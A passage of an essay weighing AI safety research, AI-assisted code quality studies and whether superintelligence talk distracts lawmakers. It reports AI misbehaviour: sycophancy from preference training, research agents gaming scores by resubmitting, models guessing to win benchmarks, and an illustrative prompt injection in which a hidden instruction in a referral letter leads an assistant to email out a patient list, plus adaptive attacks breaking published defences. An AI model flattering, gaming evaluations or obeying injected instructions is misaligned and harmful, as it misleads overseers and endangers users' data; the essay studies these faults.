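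Thorstad also faults calculations that remove one danger and ignore the rest, because a person saved from AI may still die in a pandemic. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to complete only four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. A third mistake is to assume the population will stay high, though it may shrink.

The table applies the first two corrections to the same $200 million, counting 10 billion lives per century.

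| Lives that count | Cost per life if the cut in risk is one in a million | Cost per life if it is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | $25,000 | $25 million |
| Future people, if the risk stays at 20% a century | $4,000 | $4 million |
| Future people, if the risk falls to 0.1% a century after this one | $20 | $20,000 |
| Bostrom's 10^16 future people | 2 cents | $20 |

If the risk stays high in every century, the research costs about as much per life saved as bed nets when its odds of success are one in a million, and is a terrible buy when they are one in a billion. Its estimated value becomes astronomical again only if this century is unusually dangerous and later ones are very safe. Some people believe this, often because they expect a well-behaved superintelligence to protect humanity from all other threats.

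Supporters don't need the astronomical numbers, however. The first row includes only people alive today, and the research is still a reasonable purchase if it cuts the risk by one in a million. People who think AI may kill everyone within a few years can want to prevent it without holding any theory about future generations.

### How learning from preferences made chatbots usable

Another objection is that safety research may speed up the race to build superintelligence, by making AI more useful or reassuring people that it is safe. The best example of this is also the best evidence that long-term safety research has improved today's software.

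In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including the safety researcher Paul Christiano, showed how to train a machine towards a goal that nobody can easily write down. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one. Companies later used the same method on language models. In outline, it works like this:

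1. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one.
2. Engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

In the usual formula, if two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))). An answer that scores two points higher should win about 88% of the time.

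Early language models continued whatever text they were given, so they might respond to a question with more questions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred a small model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. The small model had been trained with human demonstrations and comparisons, and ChatGPT, which came out later that year, used the same approach. Some of the people who invented it did this research because they feared much stronger AI, and anyone who finds chatbots useful has benefited from their work.

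Preference learning rewards answers that people approve of, including some wrong ones. A doctor who asks about a dose and can't spot a mistake may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one. Flattery, known in AI research as sycophancy, can also win approval. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that sycophancy got worse as chat models became more capable. It found almost the same pattern in base models, which have not yet had this kind of training, so preference learning can't be the only cause. It also found that chat models were worse than base models at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

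ChatGPT's success brought a lot of investment into AI, so people who object that safety research speeds up the AI race have a point. Supporters can reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to find a way to steer AI anyway, and that nobody could control a stronger AI without one. Nobody can test what would have happened without the research. But the example makes it hard to argue both that safety research is useless speculation about the future and that it has made AI products too successful.

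### Safety research on today's systems

Much of what researchers publish as AI safety concerns ordinary failures. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) screened nearly 2,800 papers and reviewed 383, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest of eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, for example a program that reads clear medical scans well but fails on a blurred one. Other large groups covered systems that nobody can monitor properly and systems whose designers misunderstood what users needed. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed extinction.

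They argue that linking safety too closely with extinction may drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Their review is good evidence against the assumption that all AI safety research is about the far future, but weaker evidence about long-term safety research itself. They searched for words such as "robust", which engineers use for many present problems, and left out forums where much of the long-term work appears. Many of the researchers they count probably never thought about superintelligence, so long-term funders can't take credit for their work. The search also ended in November 2023, before most of the recent growth in AI.

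Ren and colleagues asked whether safety tests measure anything besides general ability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.79 for a test of how well a model's answers please people, and 0.81 for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. About half of the safety tests tracked general ability closely. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

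Other tests gave the opposite result. More capable models knew more that could help someone make biological weapons, and they were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards. Ren and colleagues therefore advised safety researchers to work on problems that bigger models won't solve by themselves. This resembles Boris Cherny's advice to leave a weakness alone if the next model will probably fix it.

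Safetywashing is a waste of money or worse for a donor who wants to prevent extinction, because the money funds capability work labelled as safety research. But it matters little to somebody who just wants software to work whether a chatbot makes fewer mistakes because of safety research or a bigger model. The correlations also don't show that any particular safety method works only by making models more capable. A method can make one model more truthful without improving anything else, even if bigger models are usually more truthful too. The models Ren and colleagues tested are also now more than two years old.

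### Ten failures that AI helped to reduce

More recent work suggests that some of this research is becoming very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception and power seeking, which worry people who fear superintelligence, as well as hallucination, privacy violations and prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in a document it reads. A hospital using AI today would want to avoid all of these.

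For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a model, sharing their results. They worked for up to 48 hours, and each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. To prevent the agents from improving results on one test at the expense of others, Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of its gains on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall.

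The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had each spent up to eight hours on their own ideas. The agents beat the best of these ideas after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the agents could learn from about 150 attempts while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas at all.

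An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Excluding chips, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, less than a researcher's pay for one day. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training.

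These results support the claim that safety research can improve present products, but they have limits. Chen and colleagues checked for damage only to mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. They didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks. They also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

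Falling prices also give funders of safety research the same reason to wait that the hospital manager has. Waiting could make sense if there is a good test for the fault and users can put up with the fault in the meantime.

Waiting is much riskier for research whose results nobody can easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case in which the AI doing the research isn't sabotaging it and appears to have found a solution. People and other AI systems find the work convincing, but they all miss the same mistakes, so a company confidently releases a dangerous successor. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing tests can measure. For problems those tests can't measure, waiting can work only if somebody first finds ways to check the answers, which is itself long-term safety research.

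## What studies show about the quality of software built with AI

One Happy Fellow, Graham and Duffield disagree about whether AI adds technical debt faster than it helps remove it, but none of them measured this. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to, mostly by examining public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Their results provide a fair amount of evidence about whether software has got worse, but much less about Lanier's claim that people neglect software because they expect better AI, since the groups studied code and didn't ask the programmers what they expected.

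### Projects before and after they adopt AI

Most of these studies rely on static analysis, in which a program checks code for suspicious patterns without running it. Some warnings point to real bugs, but many point only to untidy code, such as an unused variable. The same tools also score complexity. On one common scale, each condition or loop adds a point, plus another for every condition or loop it sits inside. Three conditions in a row score three points, while three nested inside one another score six, because a reader has to keep all of them in mind at once. Neither the warnings nor the scores measure how often software fails, and a program with hundreds of warnings can still run reliably.

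*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed. Suppose warnings rise from 100 to 156 among the adopters and from 100 to 120 among the others over the same months. The rise to 120 presumably has causes other than Cursor, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 156 divided by 120, an increase of 30%.

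That figure was in fact the paper's estimate for warnings. Complexity rose by about 42%, although one passage gives 25%. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as expected. This gain disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

He and colleagues think the accumulated debt slows projects down, but it can't explain why the gain faded so fast. By their estimate, complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain. They suspect many programmers got excited, became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. At least half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so a few people losing interest could produce this pattern.

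The extra warnings mostly reflect extra code. After He and colleagues accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher than in comparable projects. The study therefore doesn't show that AI produces more warnings per line than people do. This is a fair defence of the tool, but users are affected by all the faults in a program, however many lines it has.

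*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to coding agents, which write whole changes and submit them for approval. It followed 518 projects that had each received at least ten such changes. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Projects new to AI also sped up, adding 77% more lines of code. Projects that already used AI editors got the extra complexity without any lasting gain in speed.

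Some of this growth began too early for agents to have caused it. Two months before an agent made its first change, the projects that already used AI editors had significantly higher complexity than the matched projects. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", and the 39% is probably best read as an upper estimate for those projects.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the same projects to see whether it matters if a team writes instructions for its AI tools, such as telling agents to run a checking program before they call a change finished. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, complexity rose by 53% in those without written instructions and by 27% in those with them. Warnings rose by 24% and 14%, respectively.

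A few pages of instructions would be an easy remedy, but the evidence that they work is weak, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating". Assuming the two groups are independent, the published margins of error imply that chance alone would produce a gap in complexity this large nearly one time in five. Teams that write instructions may also test more carefully or use better models. And since the researchers looked for instructions only at the end of the period, some teams may have written them long after they started using agents.

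### What becomes of the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, studied individual changes instead of whole projects. They collected about 302,600 changes that bore the signature of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like"). They ran static analysis on the code before and after each change, then checked whether the problems that change introduced were still in the latest version.

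About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", which make code harder to understand or maintain but don't necessarily break anything. About one change in 180 introduced the kind of fault that can make a program fail, most often a reference to a variable that didn't exist.

Of the problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 23% remained in the latest version of the code. Problems introduced more than nine months earlier were about as likely to remain as those less than three months old. This suggests that programmers tend to remove a problem quickly or not at all. In one project, code that silently hid errors lasted a few hours. In another, a reference to a missing variable, which crashed the program whenever that code ran, lasted 42 days.

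The assistants also cleaned up older code, fixing about 440,000 code smells while introducing about 433,000. But they introduced about one and a half security problems for every one they fixed. Liu and colleagues didn't run the same analysis on changes that people wrote, so these numbers can't show whether AI is worse than people. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

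*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 changes that five AI agents proposed on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025 with 4,027 that people proposed in some of the same projects. Kraishan checked whether the project undid each accepted change within 90 days, because an undone change is a much better sign of trouble than a warning.

| Author of the change | Proposed changes accepted | Accepted changes undone within 90 days |
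|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| People | 76% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions. Risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, perhaps because its changes were much longer than those of people or the other agents. On several measures the agents differed more from one another than from people, so "AI-written code" may be too broad a category to be useful.

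The agents may have done well partly because people gave them easier jobs. Reviewers also kept out many of the weaker changes, accepting fewer than half of Copilot's. The results therefore apply only to code that somebody approved. Even so, they are good evidence against the belief that AI-written code is generally worse than human code. Newer models that are better at programming have since replaced the ones Kraishan studied.

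Individual changes can hold up well while whole projects accumulate problems, because AI can increase the number of changes. Suppose the hospital's engineers make 20 changes a month to the booking system and have to undo one in ten. If they make 40 changes of the same quality with AI, they have to undo four a month instead of two, and the clerks have to deal with twice as many breakdowns.

### More failures in use, and a doubtful 242%

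Evidence about failures is more useful than evidence about warnings, because users notice failures but not warnings. Every year DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys people who build software. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered in 2025 (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). The survey measures what DORA calls "instability" by asking how many of their releases cause trouble for users and how many are unplanned repairs.

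Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that people who relied more on AI reported more instability than otherwise similar people who relied on it less, but also better code, better products and faster delivery. The previous year's survey also found more instability, an estimated 7.2% increase for every 25% increase in AI adoption, but it found slightly slower delivery.

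DORA's researchers no longer call these differences effects of AI, because a survey taken at a single moment can compare people but can't show what caused the differences between them. They suspect that AI helps programmers write code while testing and release procedures fail to keep up, which fits the example of the hospital's 40 changes. Their analysis also found no sign that teams with AI can repair failures so fast that the failures hardly matter, which is a common defence of speed. Instability was associated with worse products and more burnout however much people relied on AI.

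People are not very good judges of their own work, though. Google's report cites an experiment by METR in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, while the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The improvement in code quality that people report may be partly imagined too. They are less likely to be mistaken about failures, because somebody usually has to fix them.

A much more alarming figure comes from Faros, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering work and spending on AI. Faros used records covering 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Incidents per change were 242.7% higher in the periods of highest use, and monthly incidents were 57.9% higher. The first result has spread in 2026 as the claim that AI raises incidents per change by 242%. tianpan.co's *DORA in the Age of AI* (2026) wrongly credits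 it to DORA's 2025 report, and *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) wrongly credits it to a 2026 DORA report on whether AI pays for itself.

The second blog post gives the same two figures, rounded, so people are almost certainly citing one dataset under two names. Faros may have added to the confusion by listing its own results on a page called *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*. The post also says that in DORA's own model the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, a far smaller deterioration.

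Faros's figures are also hard to reconcile. If incidents rose by 57.9% while incidents per change rose by 242.7%, the number of changes must have fallen by more than half. But Faros reports that each developer merged 16.2% more changes. With the same number of developers, incidents per change would then have risen by only about 36%. Perhaps Faros averaged each figure separately over its customers, and a few companies with few changes and many incidents could have pushed up the average for incidents per change. Whatever the reason, 242.7% is a poor guide to what happens at a typical company. Faros also describes the figure inconsistently, calling it a probability in a heading and then warning in the text below that it "is a ratio, not a probability".

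More recent evidence is encouraging. CircleCI analysed over 22 million automated runs from August 2026, in which programs build and test new code. Its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, reported that success rates for the main version of customers' code had recovered from a five-year low, and that teams were repairing broken versions sooner. Most teams still weren't delivering any faster, because unfinished work was piling up. CircleCI sells testing, so it too has a commercial interest in these findings, but its figures are a reason not to assume that the problems of 2025 will last.

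### Invented answers and hidden instructions

AI products have some faults that careful programming can't remove. The best known is hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors result naturally from training. A model can learn spelling rules from many examples, but no rule lets it work out a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the researchers expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

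A model could still avoid the errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think models rarely do this because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess.

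"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it must be to answer and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the required confidence. If t is 75%, the penalty is three points. A model that is 20% sure would then lose 2.2 points on average by guessing, so it should answer "I don't know", while one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6 points on average and should give its answer.

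OpenAI compared two of its own models on a test of short factual questions. The older one got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer one got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but the newer one would be much better for use in a hospital.

This explanation supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' complaint that researchers chase benchmark scores. A known fault has persisted partly because companies compete on tests that reward it. But a company can want the highest score without believing in superintelligence, since customers and investors look at the rankings too.

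Prompt injection is hard to fix because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If a hospital uses an assistant to sort referral letters, someone could send a letter with a hidden instruction, in white type, to email the patient list to an outside address. Human readers wouldn't see the instruction, but the assistant might follow it.

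*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had stopped nearly every attack in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they broke through most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Even without a model that can resist every such attack, the hospital can bar the assistant that reads letters from sending any email, so that a successful attack does little harm. This is ordinary security engineering, but it makes the product less useful, which may be why companies are slow to recommend it. They are still looking for a fix, though. Hallucination and prompt injection were among the ten faults that Chen and colleagues' agents reduced in August 2026.

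### Competition, heavy use and old habits

On balance, heavy use of AI seems to have made software projects more complex and releases somewhat less stable, at least with the tools of 2024 and 2025. There are simpler explanations for this than expectations of still better AI, though those expectations might be the cause.

The simplest explanation for problems in software built with AI is that people use the tools a lot and produce more code than they can check. This would happen even if every programmer expected AI to stop improving tomorrow. Faros found that reviewers took much longer over each change, and that 31% more changes were merged without any review. Those figures come from a vendor, but Google's researchers reached a similar view from their surveys, that procedures were overloaded.

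Competition is another explanation. Google's report describes adoption as "driven as much by hype and fear of missing out" as by informed strategy. One interviewee worried about a hard deadline from managers who now expected more features in less time. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second". Software companies rushed releases long before they had AI, and Lanier complained about it in 2000.

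Programmers who work without agents also commonly write unreliable code. Projects undid 11.5% of the human changes in Kraishan's sample. People who assume that software was nearly faultless before AI will blame AI for many problems it didn't cause.

Belief may still matter indirectly. A manager who expects AI to transform the industry may buy agents for every team, and the agents may then produce more changes than the testers can handle. The belief would then lead to more failures, but not in the way Lanier described, because nobody has decided to live with a known fault. More testing would help this manager's users whatever the manager believes, whereas the programmers Lanier had in mind would first need a reason to care about faults.

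Anthropic expects very powerful AI soon, and Boris Cherny tells people to build for models that don't exist yet. The company has still put a lot of effort into checking and repairing code, which is some evidence against the idea that strong belief in AI usually leads to neglect. When it released an automated code reviewer in March 2026, it said it used the tool on nearly all of its own changes, and that the share receiving substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Sumner's rewrite of Bun, which fixed 128 bugs, is maintenance on a scale that few companies would have attempted without AI.

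Anthropic was advertising a product, and a reviewer's comment doesn't necessarily prevent a failure. One company's experience also can't settle the question, because Anthropic can use its own models cheaply and has a reputation for reliability to protect. But the example shows that people can expect a great deal from future AI and still work hard on faults in today's software. They may even have more reason to, since a company whose AI writes most of its code will soon be in trouble if nobody checks that code.

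Companies with less at stake in AI are adapting as well. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify reviewed its quality controls after AI had more than doubled the number of code changes. The company changed its testing, expanded its ability to undo bad releases and automated more of its maintenance. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' results point weakly in the same direction. Teams that write instructions for agents presumably take AI seriously, and their code grew complex more slowly than the code of teams that wrote none.

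### How to test the effect of belief

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study that should show whether AI agents leave more technical debt than human programmers. The researchers will take problems that programmers solved before 2021, restore each program to its state before the repair, and have AI agents solve the same problem without seeing the human solution. Because people and agents will face identical tasks, task difficulty can't explain any difference in the results. The study can't show whether belief in future AI leads people to put off repairs, since nobody in it has to choose between repairing a fault and waiting.

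To test whether expectations about AI affect software maintenance, an experiment would have to change those expectations without changing teams' tools, deadlines or budgets. Researchers could recruit teams that maintain ordinary software and give each a list of 20 known faults in its own program. They would show a random half of the teams Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and the other half the expert panel's median date of 2050 for AGI. Both forecasts are real, so the researchers wouldn't have to deceive anyone. Each team would then decide which faults to repair that quarter.

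If teams with the late forecast postpone fixing 40% of their faults and teams with the early one postpone 50%, belief has an effect. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 390 independent decisions in each group. Decisions within a team aren't independent, because a cautious manager will be cautious about most things. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between decisions in the same team, the experiment would need about 56 teams in each group, or about 110 in total. Google's annual survey reaches far more people than this experiment would need.

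The researchers should also ask the teams beforehand what they expect from AI, since a forecast won't change the views of people who have already made up their minds. A third group could read only about the next model, due in six months. Cherny's advice depends on that kind of expectation, which has little to do with expecting superintelligence and might have quite different effects.

Even if a study found that belief in future AI leads teams to postpone repairs, that wouldn't prove the belief harms users, because waiting is sometimes cheaper. Researchers would need to follow the faults for a year or so and record what each one cost, who paid, and whether better tools later fixed it. They would also have to leave out faults that could hurt someone, such as one that causes a wrong dose, so the study would miss the cases where neglect matters most.

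## Whether superintelligence takes attention and money from present faults

Voters, lawmakers and donors, as well as programmers, decide how much effort goes into fixing unreliable software. These outsiders mostly decide without seeing the code, and critics think superintelligence takes up too much of their attention and money. Attention is easier to study than money, because a researcher can show people a frightening headline and then ask what worries them.

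### What frightening headlines do

In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people shouldn't care about both. The editorial assumed that one worry pushes out the other, an idea known as the distraction hypothesis. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in all.

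Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The second read about harms AI does now, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

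Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. With so many tests, a few would look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter standard. The table compares people who read about catastrophe with people who read nothing.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Clear by the stricter standard? |
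|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Very nearly |
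| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do harm now. Every group thought that AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely.

In Study 2, by contrast, people who had read about catastrophe thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. Study 3 didn't reproduce this. Its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way, which rules out a fall of 0.42 but not one of 0.1. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

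This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction hypothesis, but it only shows the effect of reading five headlines once. Years of alarming news could have a different effect. The present harms in the study were also things like biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs, and it didn't measure whether people had become more tolerant of software that crashes.

A bigger limit is that a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a minister with one free morning has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result is evidence about individuals and doesn't settle what institutions discuss, fund and regulate. Hoes and Gilardi don't claim more than this. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term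 risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Why worries about AI may go together

More often than not, worry about one risk from AI probably increases worry about others, because people who learn of a new way a technology could go wrong rarely become more relaxed about the old ways. For example, a hospital board that hears a talk about runaway AI may then ask how its existing software could harm patients.

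Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, once argued that concern about catastrophic AI distracts from AI's present harms, but said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thought the argument had failed for public policy as well as for individual opinion, since people who campaign about present harms and people who fear catastrophe had benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

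Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as critics make it in the press:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it does these things, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

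Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every part of the argument that superintelligence distracts from present faults. They argue that ChatGPT's success explains the rise in AI investment better than fear does, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries because they are rich and powerful. Companies also react quickly when their current products embarrass them. In February 2024, Google withdrew a feature of its Gemini model that had been generating historically inaccurate pictures. Politicians act on present harms too. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone who worries about extinction may see little point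 in cleaning biased text out of training data.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so he has a stake in the answer. His argument is careful, but most of its evidence is examples of present harms getting some attention. Critics could accept all these examples and still say that present harms would have got more attention if there had been less focus on existential risk. SB 1047 arguably supports the critics, since California's legislators spent months on a bill about catastrophe and got no law until Newsom signed a milder bill a year later.

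### When people have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, ran a test in which people did have to choose. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, a respondent saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw a typical message three or four times, which was enough to rank the messages.

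Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it came fourth out of six. Search data also suggest that the public has little interest in existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues found that few people searched for "AI extinction", even after famous scientists warned of it. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides connected with chatbots.

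This makes it hard to believe that fear of superintelligence has displaced the public's other worries about AI. But the test did not measure whether hearing one message weakens another, and none of its themes was unreliable software. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want the public to demand regulation, partly because they take the risk of extinction seriously. The researchers advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. If campaigners follow this advice, fear of future AI will lead them to draw attention to present harms, the opposite of what the critics describe.

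### Lawmakers' time

The case that superintelligence distracts from present faults is stronger for lawmakers than for the public, because lawmakers have limited time. In his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 9, 2025), O’Sullivan says that in America, Britain and the European Union "political energy clusters around future, speculative systems". He gives an example from each. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and labour, but made its most forceful demands on companies that train very large models. Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks, now part of its AI Security Institute. The EU's AI Act has a section on systemic risks from general models, although he acknowledges that it also regulates present harms.

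The American example was out of date when the essay appeared, because President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Federal documents as a whole don't fit the claim either. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 federal laws, proposals and other documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Of these, 332 mentioned security flaws in AI systems and 261 mentioned AI that fails to perform reliably. Only 38 mentioned AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, which is the danger at the centre of most fears of superintelligence. Another 123 mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as deception and help with weapons, which are a concern with both present and future models.

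This is the best available test of O'Sullivan's claim about America, but it has weaknesses. An AI model classified the documents, and a failed bill counts as much as a major executive order. O'Sullivan was writing about where the strongest obligations fall, and counting mentions can't establish that. The figures are also discouraging for people who want reliable software. Federal authorities evidently know that reliability is a problem, but they usually give it only a sentence or two. Only 71 documents, about a tenth of the total, described detailed measures for making AI perform reliably.

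O'Sullivan's argument is stronger for Britain, where Rishi Sunak called an international summit on existential risk from AI in 2023. Even there, the House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that later summits moved on to AI investment and adoption.

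Enthusiasm for AI may take more attention and money from present faults than fear of it does. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) searched about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026 for what politicians said about AI and work. Of the responses politicians proposed, 55% involved adopting AI or investing in it, and 22% involved regulating or restricting it. Speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of the total each year. The study leaves out other debates about AI, so it can't show how often parliaments discussed catastrophe, but it suggests that most governments mainly want more AI sooner.

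In the month O'Sullivan's essay came out, a US House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. By August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only enacted law in the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of selected bills. The act requires websites to remove sexual images, real or faked, published without the subject's consent. Much of the list concerns fraud, robocalls, deceptive election advertisements and children's use of chatbots.

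In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in Washington afterwards, most visible among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Mythos alarmed people because it could break into existing software, so in this case paying attention to advanced AI also meant paying attention to present faults.

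Bills about advanced AI then multiplied, with little result. In September, one senator was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", another wanted to ban superintelligence and a third had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote on any of them. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer without reaching the House floor.

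On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious bills on the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Each would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, a provision aimed at a future its sponsors fear. O'Sullivan's description thus fits Congress better now than when he wrote it.

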